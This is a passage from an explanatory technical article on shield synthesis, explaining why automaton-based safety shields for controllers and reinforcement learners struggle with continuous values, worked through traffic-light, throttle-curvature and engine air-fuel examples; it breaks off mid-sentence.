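# Safety rules over continuous values: why automaton-based shields cannot handle them directly, and what is done instead

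## How an automaton-based shield is built

A shield is a component that checks each of a controller's actions while the system runs, passes the safe ones and replaces any that would break a stated safety rule. The controller may be a neural network that nobody can verify, or a circuit too large to check exhaustively. The shield can still be small, because it only has to enforce the rule. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed the idea for digital hardware. Two years later, a group that included both Bloem and Könighofer extended it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize reward. Some of those trials may well be dangerous.

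To build an automaton-based shield, an engineer states the safety rule in a formal language, and an algorithm computes a shield that is guaranteed to enforce it. The classical algorithm uses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads symbols from a fixed list. This suits rules about traffic lights, valves and grid squares, but not a rule such as "the sharper the curve, the less throttle", which relates quantities that take infinitely many values.

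### The rule and its letters

Bloem and colleagues use the running example of a traffic light controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road. It has one input, p, which is 1 when an emergency vehicle approaches. Its two outputs, h and f, are the lights for the highway and the farm road, each red (r) or green (g). A *letter* gives the values of all inputs and outputs at one time step. For example, 0gr means no emergency vehicle, highway green, farm road red. The three two-valued signals give eight letters, which make up the *alphabet*. With m input bits and n output bits, the alphabet has 2^(m+n) letters. A *trace* is an endless sequence of letters, one per time step.

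The crossing has three rules. Both roads must never have green at once; when an emergency vehicle approaches, both must have red; and the lights may not jump from gr to rg, or back, without passing through rr. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to Pnueli in 1977, can express all three. It adds to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" a few operators about time, of which two matter here. G a ("always a") holds if a is true at every step from now on, and X a ("next a") holds if a is true one step later. Writing h and f for "this road has green", the rules become:

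- G ¬(h ∧ f)
- G (p → ¬h ∧ ¬f)
- G (h → X ¬f) ∧ G (f → X ¬h)

The last line depends on the first. Because the two lights are never green at the same time, a green highway light followed immediately by a green farm road light must be the forbidden jump.

All three are *safety properties*. Any trace that violates a safety property does so after finitely many steps, and no continuation can repair the violation. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because no finite record of a flight can refute it. Bloem and colleagues turned such properties into safety properties by adding a deadline. The resulting automaton needs many states when the deadline is long, because a finite automaton counts by having a state for each number. For "p happens eventually", a deadline of 256 steps produced an automaton with 259 states.

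### From the formula to an automaton

A *safety automaton* consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a subset of states marked safe, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and letter. A trace obeys the rule if the automaton stays in safe states while reading the trace letter by letter. Three safe states are enough for the crossing: H (the highway has green), F (the farm road has green) and B (both have red). Every forbidden step leads to an error state.

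| State | 0rr | 0gr | 0rg | 0gg | 1rr | 1gr | 1rg | 1gg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | B | H | error | error | B | error | error | error |
| B | B | H | F | error | B | error | error | error |
| F | B | error | F | error | B | error | error | error |

Only the rule about jumps needs the states. A fixed truth table is enough for the other two, and the shield that Bloem and colleagues computed for them had three logic gates and no memory.

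Kupferman and Vardi showed how to turn any safety formula of LTL into such an automaton mechanically. According to *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017), the number of states may grow doubly exponentially with the length n of the formula (as 2 to the power 2^n), and the number of transitions grows exponentially with the number of signals. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) restates the known result that the doubly exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

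### The game against the environment

An automaton of this kind detects a violation only when it happens, which is too late for a shield. To find the states from which a violation can no longer be prevented, the construction treats the automaton as a *safety game*. In each round, the environment chooses an input, the system responds with an output, and the automaton reads the pair as one letter and changes state. The system wins if the automaton never reaches the error state. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. A rule is *realizable* if some controller can satisfy it forever in every environment, which is true exactly when the starting state is in the winning region.

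A state can be safe even though the shield can no longer guarantee that the system will avoid an error. Bloem and colleagues give a three-state example. In state r0, the system must copy its input to its output; if it does not, the automaton moves to r1. State r1 is not an error state, but the next input alone decides whether the automaton moves to the error state, and the shield cannot control inputs. The winning region therefore contains only r0, and the shield has to intervene before the automaton moves from r0 to r1. If the automaton started in r1, the rule would be unrealizable.

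The algorithm finds the lost states by working backwards:

1. Put the error state into a set D.
2. Add every state in which the environment has some input such that every possible output leads into D.
3. Repeat the previous step until it adds nothing. The states outside D form the winning region.

In symbols, each round adds to D every state q for which there is an input x such that, for all outputs y, δ(q, x, y) lies in D, where δ is the transition function. The loop must end because there are finitely many states and every round except the last adds at least one. The order of "there is" and "for all" depends on who moves first. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone that chooses a direction before the wind either diverts it or leaves it on course. A grid cell next to a building is then dangerous if, for every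 direction the drone could choose, there is a possible wind that would push it into the wall.

At the crossing, the loop stops at once. The output rr leads to B from H, B and F, for either value of p, so the environment can never force the error. All three states are therefore winning, and the rules are realizable. The remaining step is to write down the core of the shield, a table of allowed actions that lists, for each state and input, the outputs that keep the automaton in the winning region. When p = 1, only rr is allowed. When p = 0, the allowed outputs are rr and gr in H, rr and rg in F, and all three in B.

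Bloem and colleagues wanted the shield to disturb an existing design as little as possible, so they also had to decide how it should judge the controller after correcting it. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller orders gg. The shield may put out rg or rr instead, but then it is unclear whether to judge the controller's next move from state F or state B. The shield therefore keeps both states as candidates and drops whichever one the next letter rules out. Bloem and colleagues tested the shield on a controller with two planted bugs. At step 7 of the recorded run, the controller jumped from rg to gr. The shield put out rr for one step and let gr through on the next. If it had put out rg, it would have had to overrule the controller a second time. At step 12, with an emergency vehicle approaching, the controller ordered green for the farm road, and the shield put out rr instead.

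Their tool computed this shield in a fraction of a second. It did less well on a bus arbiter, a circuit that shares out access to a common data line. It took 0.1 seconds for one set of rules with 12 automaton states and six signals, but produced no result within an hour for another set with 12 states and ten signals. The four extra signals increased the alphabet from 64 letters to 1,024, which may explain the difference, though the rules also differed.

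### Shielding a learner

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues placed the shield either before or after the learner. A shield before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield after the learner checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe; the 2018 conference version describes only this arrangement. A shield after the learner works with any learning algorithm, even one whose behaviour no longer changes, but it can obscure which action led to a reward. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield chose. To restrict the learner less, Alshiekh and colleagues also let it rank actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path.

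The crossing needed no model of the environment, since an emergency vehicle may arrive at any moment. A car heading for a cliff does need one, because it has to brake long before the edge, and how long before depends on how cars move. The construction therefore also takes a finite *abstraction* of the environment. An observer function maps each real state to a label, and an automaton that reads pairs of action and label accepts every sequence the real environment can produce. It may also accept sequences the environment can't produce, which can make the shield more restrictive than necessary but never less safe. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the abstraction can be finite even if the environment has infinitely many states.

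Their hot-water tank shows how. It holds 100 litres. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 flow out whatever the valve does. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve, once switched, must keep its setting for three seconds. In LTL the valve rule for closing reads

G ((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

and there is a matching one for opening. The automaton for the rules has six states besides the error state. The abstraction cuts the water level into a hundred bands of one litre each. The game is then played on pairs, one state from each automaton: 6 × 100 pairs, plus one state for "rule broken" and one for "the environment did something the abstraction excludes", 602 in all. The backward computation runs on these.

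The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, a limit that was computed rather than written into the rules. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds. With up to 2 litres a second flowing in and possibly nothing flowing out, the level can rise by 6 litres, and the highest permitted level is 99.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield always leaves at least one action allowed, as long as the environment conforms to the abstraction. They also prove that it is as *permissive* as it can be, meaning that it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. But a coarse abstraction is consistent with many environments, most of them nothing like the real one, so a shield built on it can be *intrusive*, overriding actions that are in fact safe.

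An automaton-based shield can handle some continuous quantities, such as the level of water in a tank. It works for the tank because the rule compares the level with two fixed marks and one-litre bands are fine enough for the physics. The car in the 2018 experiments is similar. Its position and heading vary almost continuously, but the shield receives only eight sensor bits, each indicating whether a wall is less than 60 pixels away on that sensor's side, so there are at most 256 different readings. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In both cases a person chose the thresholds beforehand, and the rule never needed to compare one changing quantity with another.

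### What the guarantee covers

Könighofer and colleagues write in a survey in *Communications of the ACM* that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". If the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it. A shield can ensure that the system never enters a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a camera has classified the object ahead correctly. Within the model, the guarantee may be absolute, as in the games above, or probabilistic. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the agent can afterwards keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps below a threshold. The number of steps is limited because any small recurring risk becomes a near certainty over an unlimited time. In their demonstration with a drone in gusty wind, the drone took a longer route around a building and earned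 less reward with a shield that allowed no risk than with shields that had thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent.

Most of this work assumes that someone can supply a model. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) removes that requirement by using an algorithm to infer the model from the learner's experience during training. The inferred model is still a finite machine over a finite alphabet, and the strict guarantee is lost. The shield reduced the number of undesired events but did not rule them out.

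The survey's exposition assumes finitely many states and discrete time. It says that shielding extends to continuous state and action spaces, but that the theory is harder and the computation heavier. It lists several quite different ways to do this, including discretisation and a version of LTL whose elementary statements are about numbers, but doesn't offer a single standard method. Size is a limit even in the finite case. The best current approaches handle environments with billions of states, and Könighofer and colleagues expect real applications to need far more.

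### Where the construction runs through a list

The transition function needs an entry for every state and every letter. The crossing has 24 entries, all shown in the table above. The tank, with a hundred bands and two valve settings, has 200 letters, so each state needs 200 entries. The product with the environment model pairs every state of one automaton with every state of the other, and the backward computation checks all inputs and outputs for each pair it visits. The table of allowed actions has a row for every combination of state and observation. Current tools automate much of this work but still enumerate the combinations. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the environment model from a simulated grid world and then computes the risk of every state-action pair.

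Good implementations avoid writing the lists out one entry at a time. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (2022) notes that some synthesis algorithms skip the deterministic automaton, which takes a lot of computation, and Bloem and colleagues solved their games with binary decision diagrams, a compressed way to store large sets of bit patterns. Even with compression, each letter must be a fixed number of bits, and the argument that the backward computation terminates still relies on there being finitely many states. A throttle that may take any value from 0 to 1 gives infinitely many letters, and if the rule or the model must also carry such values from one step to the next, there are infinitely many states as well.

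## A throttle limit that depends on road curvature

A car's tyres have limited grip, which they use both to follow a bend and to accelerate. The sharper the bend, the less throttle the driver can safely use. The throttle limit therefore changes continuously with the road's curvature, unlike the fixed marks for the hot-water tank.

### From tyre grip to a rule

Curvature κ is one divided by the radius of a bend, so a bend with a radius of 50 m has κ = 0.02 per metre. To follow it at speed v, a car of mass m needs a sideways force of mv²κ. The tyres can supply at most μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². The mass cancels out, which leaves

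v²κ ≤ μg.

With μ = 0.8, a plausible value for dry asphalt, the 50 m bend allows a speed of √(0.8 × 9.81 / 0.02), or about 19.8 m/s (71 km/h). Racing software uses much the same formula. *A Sequential Two-Step Algorithm for Fast Generation of Vehicle Racing Trajectories* (Kapania, Subosits and Gerdes, 2019) uses it as the first step in planning speeds for an autonomous Audi TTS. The builders of the scaled-down race car in *DTR* (2025) estimated μ by pulling the car sideways with a spring scale.

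A car that takes the bend at this top speed has no grip left for accelerating. At lower speeds some remains, and Kapania and colleagues calculate how much from the *friction circle*:

F_x² + F_y² ≤ (μF_z)².

Here F_x is the force along the car, F_y the sideways force, and F_z the load that presses the tyres onto the road. The share of grip left for accelerating is therefore √(1 − (v²κ/μg)²). At 12.5 m/s, the 50 m bend uses 40 per cent of the grip, but 92 per cent remains available for accelerating because the two forces act at right angles and do not simply add up.

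The planner in *Mission Performance* (2026) replaces the squares with an adjustable exponent. If the exponent were 1, the shares would simply add up, and the two together could not exceed the whole. This is stricter than the circle and much easier to work with. Suppose also that full throttle uses all the grip the car has, and that the car travels at 12.5 m/s, where v²/μg is very nearly 20. Then the throttle u, a number from 0 to 1, has to satisfy

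G (u ≤ 1 − 20κ).

| Radius | κ (1/m) | Top speed in the bend (m/s) | Share of grip left for accelerating at 12.5 m/s | Highest throttle under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 100 m | 0.01 | 28.0 | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| 50 m | 0.02 | 19.8 | 0.92 | 0.6 |
| 33 m | 0.03 | 16.2 | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| 25 m | 0.04 | 14.0 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| 20 m | 0.05 | 12.5 | 0.09 | 0 |

The rule is an illustration that no real car should rely on, because it ignores speed. Up to 12.5 m/s it is stricter than the friction circle requires, but at 19.8 m/s it still permits a throttle of 0.6 in a bend where cornering already uses all the available grip. It also assumes that no bend has a radius below 20 m, since the limit would then be negative and the throttle cannot go below zero.

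Racing systems usually limit speed rather than throttle, and they base the limit on the track ahead. A car doing 30 m/s on a straight needs at least 32 m to slow to 19.8 m/s, even if braking uses all the grip, so a limit based only on the present curvature would come too late. Kapania and colleagues therefore also work backwards along the track from each bend. The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), built for a small remote-controlled car, uses the curvature some distance ahead, and that distance depends partly on the controller's torque command.

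Some written driving rules resemble this one. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), a proposal before a UN working party would have allowed a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² at 60 km/h, falling linearly to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h. This limit also depends on a continuous quantity, but it relates sideways acceleration to speed rather than throttle to curvature. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) includes a racing-game rule that delays acceleration in sharp turns, but its thresholds for the rate of turn are fixed.

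### What thresholds lose

Each letter is now a pair of real numbers, such as (0.02, 0.5) for curvature and throttle, so the transition table would need infinitely many columns. Digital sensors deliver only finitely many values, but if curvature and throttle have 12 bits each, the table still needs 2^24 columns, nearly 17 million, to express a single inequality.

The simpler approach suggested by the tank example, giving the automaton only true-or-false signals based on a few thresholds, can allow throttle values above the limit. For example, suppose the signals are "κ above 0.03" and "u above 0.5", and the rule forbids them from being true together. This rule allows a throttle of 0.45 at κ = 0.04, where the limit is 0.2, and 0.9 at κ = 0.02, where the limit is 0.6.

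More thresholds can make the approximation safe. If we divide the curvatures from 0 to 0.05 into five equal bands and give each band the throttle limit of its sharpest bend, no forbidden throttle gets through. But at the gentle end of each band, the car loses almost 0.2 of the throttle it could have used. A hundred bands reduce this loss to 0.01, though no finite number of bands matches the original limit exactly.

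*Monadic Decomposition* (Veanes, Bjørner and colleagues, 2017) gives an exact test for whether a relation between x and y can be written as a finite combination of conditions on x alone and on y alone. Two values of x belong to the same class if they permit exactly the same values of y. The relation can be written this way if and only if there are finitely many classes. Under the throttle rule, every curvature from 0 to 0.05 permits a different range of throttles, so there are infinitely many classes and no such combination expresses the rule exactly.

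Some relations between two quantities can be split into separate conditions on each, joined by "and" and "or". For example, if x is 0 or 1 and y is a non-negative whole number, x + y ≤ 1 is equivalent to "x is 0 and y is 0 or 1, or x is 1 and y is 0". Veanes and colleagues give a more practical example, a check that two bytes form a valid character in UTF-8, a standard text encoding. The original condition combines the bytes with multiplication and remainders, but it is equivalent to requiring the first byte to be between 194 and 223 and the second between 128 and 191.

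Their algorithm looks for such a separation by repeatedly querying a solver for a value of x that belongs to none of the classes found so far. It stops if and only if the relation is separable. With the throttle rule, it might find 0.02, then 0.01, then 0.015, and never stop. Veanes and colleagues prove that, for polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, an algorithm can decide whether a separation exists before running the search.

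Thresholds cause another problem because they are not independent. The signals "κ above 0.01" and "κ above 0.03" have four combinations of true and false, but one is impossible, since any curvature above 0.03 is also above 0.01. An ordinary synthesis algorithm treats the signals as independent, so it lets the environment choose the impossible combination. Suppose the rules require a throttle of at most 0.4 when κ is above 0.03, and at least 0.6 when κ is not above 0.01. The two requirements never conflict on a real road, but both apply at once in the game if the environment chooses the impossible combination, so the algorithm wrongly reports that no controller can satisfy them. With 20 thresholds on curvature, there are over a million combinations, of which 21 can occur.

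### Counting what a monitor has to remember

A machine with finitely many states can monitor the throttle rule if each of its edges carries a condition instead of a letter. This avoids a transition table, which would need an entry for each of infinitely many letters. *The power of symbolic automata and transducers* (D'Antoni and Veanes, 2017) surveys these machines, called *symbolic automata*. The need for them arose in text processing, where the common UTF-16 encoding gives an alphabet of 65,536 letters. Combining the conditions with "and", "or" and "not" must give conditions of the same kind, and an algorithm must be able to determine whether at least one letter satisfies a given condition. For inequalities like the throttle rule, this algorithm can be an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true and reports if there are none.

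The symbolic automaton for the throttle rule has two states, "kept" and "broken". It stays in "kept" as long as u ≤ 1 − 20κ, moves to "broken" when u > 1 − 20κ, and never leaves "broken". Each condition relates κ to u, which separate thresholds on κ and u cannot do. The (κ, u) pairs (0.02, 0.5) and (0.01, 0.7) have the same effect on the automaton because both satisfy u ≤ 1 − 20κ. Every (κ, u) pair falls into one of two classes, depending on whether it satisfies this inequality. Assigning a letter to each class turns the machine into an ordinary finite automaton with a two-letter alphabet.

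The same conversion works for every symbolic automaton. It forms all combinations of the conditions and their negations, and keeps those that some letter satisfies. D'Antoni and Veanes call these *minterms*. There can be up to 2^k minterms for k conditions, and up to n^n for a deterministic automaton with n states and at most one edge from any state to another, which is ten billion for ten states. *Symbolic Automata* (2023), which extends the idea to infinite sequences, mentions the same exponential growth.

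Leaving the conditions on the edges is usually better. An algorithm can check whether a symbolic automaton accepts at least one sequence using about one solver query per edge, however large the alphabet is. *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (2015) presents a method for learning symbolic automata, including ones that read real numbers or vectors of real numbers. The method's complexity is also independent of the alphabet's size.

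The number of states a rule needs depends on what information about the past the monitor must store. Myhill and Nerode found a way to count these states in the late 1950s. Two histories belong to the same class if every possible continuation leads to the same verdict after both. A machine that put histories from different classes into the same state would give the wrong verdict on some continuation, so it needs at least one state per class. One per class is also enough, because the classical construction uses the classes themselves as the states, as Vaandrager and Midya (2020) recall in *A Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Register Automata and Symbolic Trace Languages*. The count also works for infinite alphabets, but it does not guarantee that a solver can handle the conditions on the edges.

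The throttle rule divides histories into two classes. In the first, every pair so far has satisfied the inequality, so whether a continuation satisfies the rule depends only on the continuation itself, not on whether the car has been on a straight or in a hairpin. In the second, some pair has broken the inequality, and the rule stays violated whatever follows.

A different rule lets the throttle change by at most 0.1 per step. If the next value is 0.65, a history ending at 0.55 still satisfies the rule, but one ending at 0.50 breaks it. Any two different throttle values can be separated in this way. If the higher one is at most 0.9, adding 0.1 to it gives a next value that is allowed from the higher one but not from the lower. If the lower one is at least 0.1, subtracting 0.1 from it gives a next value that is allowed from the lower one but not from the higher. Otherwise the two are more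 than 0.8 apart, and repeating either value is allowed only from that value. Every throttle value from 0 to 1 therefore has its own class, so no finite set of states is enough, whatever conditions the edges carry.

If the throttle is rounded, the rule about changes needs more states as the resolution gets finer, while the curvature rule always needs two. With steps of 0.01, the rule about changes needs 101 states for the last value and one more for "broken" (plus a starting state if the first value is free). With a 12-bit throttle, it needs over 4,000. To monitor changes without rounding, a machine has to store a number, as register automata do, and that makes many questions about such machines undecidable.

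### Four separate difficulties

Real numbers can cause four different difficulties for an automaton-based shield, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The first difficulty is the infinite alphabet. The rule "the throttle never exceeds 0.5" has almost no other difficulty. One true-or-false signal, "u above 0.5", is enough to express it, and a shield can replace any higher value with a fixed one such as 0.5.

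A throttle limit that varies with curvature is harder to handle, because no fixed set of thresholds on the two values reproduces the rule. A monitor can check the rule using an edge condition that refers to both values. In a game, this condition creates a new problem because the environment chooses the curvature and the system chooses the throttle, so neither alone controls whether the condition is true.

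The shield must also output a specific throttle setting. In the traffic light example, the hardware could carry out "both red" directly. Here, the shield's decision is that u ≤ 1 − 20κ must be true, and an engine cannot act on a truth value. The decision still has to be converted into a throttle setting, within one time step and for a curvature that nobody listed in advance.

The remaining difficulty is unbounded memory, which can arise even without real numbers. Suppose a valve sends only the letters "open" and "close", and must never have closed more often than it has opened. A monitor must distinguish every possible lead of openings over closings, and there are infinitely many, so no finite automaton can monitor the rule. A shield can also need memory because of its model of the environment. For example, whether a car can still slow down for a bend depends on its speed, a real number that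 carries over from one step to the next. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) divides the space into finitely many cells, then builds shields for limits on acceleration and jerk using a game whose states record recent history.

### Checking a throttle and choosing one

A monitor for the throttle rule receives κ and u and evaluates one inequality. It needs no model of the car and does not have to work out whether another throttle would have been better. Sakano and colleagues could therefore test controllers without looking inside them. They recorded 100 runs of a program that had learned to play Mario Kart and calculated how far each run stayed within a rule or overstepped it. They wrote their rules in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL whose basic statements are inequalities between real-valued signals. For the throttle rule, the margin at each step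 would be 1 − 20κ − u, and a run's result would be its smallest margin. A throttle of 0.9 in the 50 m bend gives −0.3. Sakano and colleagues used their results to retrain the program. The rate at which runs satisfied the rules rose by 43.8 per cent on average across six rules, in the game and in a task for a mobile robot. Neither the testing nor the retraining required an algorithm to pick a safe action while the program was running.

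Synthesis has to settle in advance whether a safe action will always exist. For the throttle rule the question is whether

for every κ from 0 to 0.05 there is a u from 0 to 1 such that u ≤ 1 − 20κ.

The rule u ≤ 1 − 20κ can always be satisfied by setting u = 0. This changes if a second rule requires the throttle to be at least 0.3, perhaps so that the car keeps moving on a slope. Both rules can then be satisfied only if 0.3 ≤ 1 − 20κ, which means that κ is at most 0.035, or a radius of at least about 29 m. In a 25 m bend, the first rule allows a throttle of at most 0.2 and the second requires at least 0.3, so no throttle satisfies both and the pair of rules is unrealizable.

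The monitor for the two rules together still needs only two states. It correctly reports the violation in the 25 m bend, but its diagram does not show that the violation was unavoidable. The engineer has to resolve the conflict, for example by restricting the car to roads without bends tighter than 29 m, which makes the rules realizable under a stated assumption about the environment, or by applying the minimum throttle only on gentle bends.

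The example also shows why the monitor's two-letter alphabet cannot be used directly in a safety game. If the system set the signal "both rules kept", it would always choose true, and the algorithm would report that the rules are realizable. If the environment set the signal, it would always choose false, and the algorithm would report that even the original throttle rule is unrealizable. The system can actually make the signal true only when κ is at most 0.035. A correct translation to a finite game has to work out these ranges of κ first.

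For the game, a solver has to determine whether every κ has a u that satisfies the condition. This is more than symbolic automata require, since testing an edge only involves finding one pair (κ, u) that satisfies it. Veanes and colleagues note that modern solvers can combine several theories, such as arithmetic and arrays, as long as formulas contain no "for all", but that the problem becomes undecidable in general when "for all" is allowed.

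Linear inequalities over the real numbers are one of the favourable cases. One can remove "there is a u" from a formula that joins such inequalities with "and" by requiring every lower limit on u to be at most every upper limit. Here the limits give 0.3 ≤ 1 − 20κ, so κ ≤ 0.035. For rules without memory, one such calculation is enough. If the rule or the model carries numbers from step to step, the algorithm must repeat the calculation in every round of the backward computation, and the rounds may never end because there are infinitely many states.

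Even when a suitable throttle is known to exist for every curvature, the shield still has to find one. The shields in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) receive the input and the controller's output, and must replace the output if the pair breaks the specification. The replacement is given by a function f, which logicians call a Skolem function, such that u = f(κ) satisfies the rule at every κ. For the throttle rule, such a function is easy to write down, since both f(κ) = 1 − 20κ and f(κ) = 0 work.

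*Shield Synthesis for Real* (2019) divides the work into two stages. A classical shield first determines which conditions should be true, and a solver then looks for real numbers that satisfy them while the system is running. The first stage must choose conditions that can all be true at once. In a 25 m bend, for example, no throttle value satisfies both "u ≤ 1 − 20κ" and "u ≥ 0.3", because the upper limit there is 0.2. When there are many solutions, a utility function selects the best.

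Suppose the controller asks for a throttle of 0.9 in the 50 m bend, where the rule permits any value from 0 to 0.6. A shield that always cut the throttle to 0 would be just as safe as one that chose the nearest permitted value, but the car would lose speed in every bend where the controller asked for slightly too much. The nearest permitted value here is 0.6, which leaves no margin for error. If the curvature reading may be off by 0.001 in either direction, the true curvature could be as high as 0.021, so the shield should choose 0.58.

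## An engine controller whose true-or-false signals stand for numbers

A petrol engine needs air and fuel in a particular ratio, which affects emissions, fuel consumption and how the car drives. The catalytic converter that cleans the exhaust gas works best at one exact ratio. In *Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark*, Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues published three models of a fuel control system, with requirements, to give researchers a realistic test case from Toyota. The most detailed model was too complex for most formal verification tools. Roohi, Wang and colleagues (2017) simulated it in *Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark* and concluded that the requirements hold for at least 98 per cent of the possible starting conditions. A shield could catch the remaining violations without anyone having to verify the controller.

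In *Shield Synthesis for Real*, Wu and colleagues built such a shield. The signal it watches is the normalised error μ = (λ − λ_ref)/λ_ref, where λ is the air-fuel ratio and λ_ref its target. Two of the requirements are:

- In power mode, |μ| stays below 0.2.
- After a switch from power mode to normal mode, |μ| settles below 0.02.

With a target of 14.7, about right for petrol, the first limit allows ratios from about 11.8 to 17.6, and the second allows only those from about 14.4 to 15.0.

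### What signal temporal logic can state

Jin and colleagues wrote their requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), the relative of LTL that Sakano and colleagues used for their Mario Kart rules. Maler and Nickovic introduced it in 2004. Each basic inequality has the form f(x) > 0, where f can be any function of the signals x, and the temporal operators carry time intervals. G_[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now, and F_[a,b] φ means that it holds at some moment in that interval. With X borrowed from LTL, the engine rules become:

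- G_[τ,T] (power → |μ| < 0.2)
- G_[τ,T] (power ∧ X normal → G_[η,ς/2] (|μ| < 0.02))

Here τ and T mark the period in which the rules apply. After the switch, the engine has η seconds to settle and must then stay within the tighter limit until ς/2 seconds have passed.

The margin that Sakano and colleagues calculated for each run is its *robustness value*, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. The value of a whole rule follows from the values of its parts:

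- The value of f(x) > 0 is f(x), and "not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- G_[a,b] takes the smallest value in the interval, and F_[a,b] takes the largest.

Suppose μ is 0.05, 0.12, 0.19 and 0.17 at four moments in power mode. The margins below 0.2 are 0.15, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.03, and the robustness value is the smallest of these, 0.01. Any signal that differs from this one by less than 0.01 at every moment also satisfies the rule. If the third reading were 0.23, the robustness value would be −0.03.

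A robustness value scores a finished recording, but a shield has to choose the next number while the system is still running, and its choice must leave a way to satisfy the rule later. Determining which choices do this can be impossible in general. Jin and colleagues point out that even for linear hybrid automata, a simple class of models that combine continuous motion with sudden switches, no algorithm can always decide which states the system can reach.

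### Planning a few steps ahead

One way around this is to look only a fixed number of steps ahead. In *Reactive Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2015) treat every future control value and state as an unknown number. Linear equations describe how each state follows from the previous one. Inequalities express the robustness value, using extra variables that are either 0 or 1 to select the smaller or larger of two numbers. The result is a *mixed-integer linear program*, which a standard solver can search for the plan that minimizes a chosen objective while keeping the robustness value positive.

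Disturbances make the problem a game again. Raman and colleagues handle them with a loop:

1. Assume one particular disturbance and find a plan that satisfies the rule under it.
2. Search for the permitted disturbance that gives this plan the lowest robustness value.
3. If that value is positive, accept the plan. Otherwise add the disturbance to the list and find a plan that copes with every disturbance on it.

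To run indefinitely, the controller carries out one step of the plan and then plans again. In a simulated building, it had to keep a room warm whenever people were in it, at the lowest cost. When the neighbouring and outside temperatures could differ from the forecast by up to 3 °F, it started heating one half-hour step earlier than when the forecast was exact. Planning took a fraction of a second per step. The thermal model had five dimensions, whereas Raman and colleagues say that methods that divide the space into cells can typically handle two or three.

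The method needs a discrete-time model of the system, and the functions in the rule must be linear. Solving mixed-integer programs is NP-hard, and nested temporal operators require a longer horizon. For example, G_[0,10] F_[1,6] φ needs a horizon of 16 time units. If the disturbances can take infinitely many values, as real numbers can, the loop may never end, so Raman and colleagues stop it after a set number of rounds and declare the problem infeasible. In a talk on the method, Raman called it a "semi-decision procedure". Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation required. *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* (2026) avoids integer variables, and *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses SMT solvers.

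A more serious limit for a shield is that the guarantee holds only if the solver finds a plan at every step. A planner with a short horizon may reach a dead end that a winning region would have ruled out in advance. Wu and colleagues therefore kept the automaton and the safety game and tried to make them work with numbers.

### An answer that no number satisfies

The obvious way to obtain an automaton is to replace each numerical condition with a true-or-false signal. Let A mean "the engine is in power mode", B1 mean |μ| < 0.2, and B2 mean |μ| < 0.02. Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified version of the second rule, in which |μ| must be below 0.02 from when the engine leaves power mode until it returns. The automaton has three states. It starts in a state where the engine has not yet used power mode and normal mode allows any value of μ. Once the engine has used power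 mode, the automaton moves to a second state, where power mode requires B1 and normal mode requires B2. Any violation leads to the third state, which is the error state.

Suppose the engine has just left power mode and μ is 0.3. Both B1 and B2 are false, so the shield has to make B2 true. In normal mode the rule does not depend on B1, and the classical construction changes as few signals as possible, so the shield leaves B1 false. Its output then requires μ to be both at least 0.2 and below 0.02, which no number satisfies.

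| μ from the system | B1, B2 before | B1, B2 after | Values of μ that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | true, true | true, true | the original 0.01 |
| 0.1 | true, false | true, true | between −0.02 and 0.02 |
| 0.3 | false, false | false, true | none |

The shield handles the moderate error correctly but fails on the large one, where it is most needed. With the curvature thresholds, an impossible combination of truth values made workable rules look unrealizable. Here the shield itself outputs the impossible combination, and the algorithm wrongly reports that the shield works.

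Comparing conditions in pairs would miss some cases. Wu and colleagues give the example of x + y ≤ 1.53, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1. Any two of these can hold together, but all three cannot, because the last two make the sum at least 2.

The shield has to correct an error in the same time step in which it occurs, so it cannot rely on a runtime search in which a solver rejects each impossible answer and the shield tries again. The next answer may be impossible too, and it is hard to predict how many attempts the shield would need.

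### Excluding impossible combinations during synthesis

Wu and colleagues instead remove the impossible combinations before the shield ever runs:

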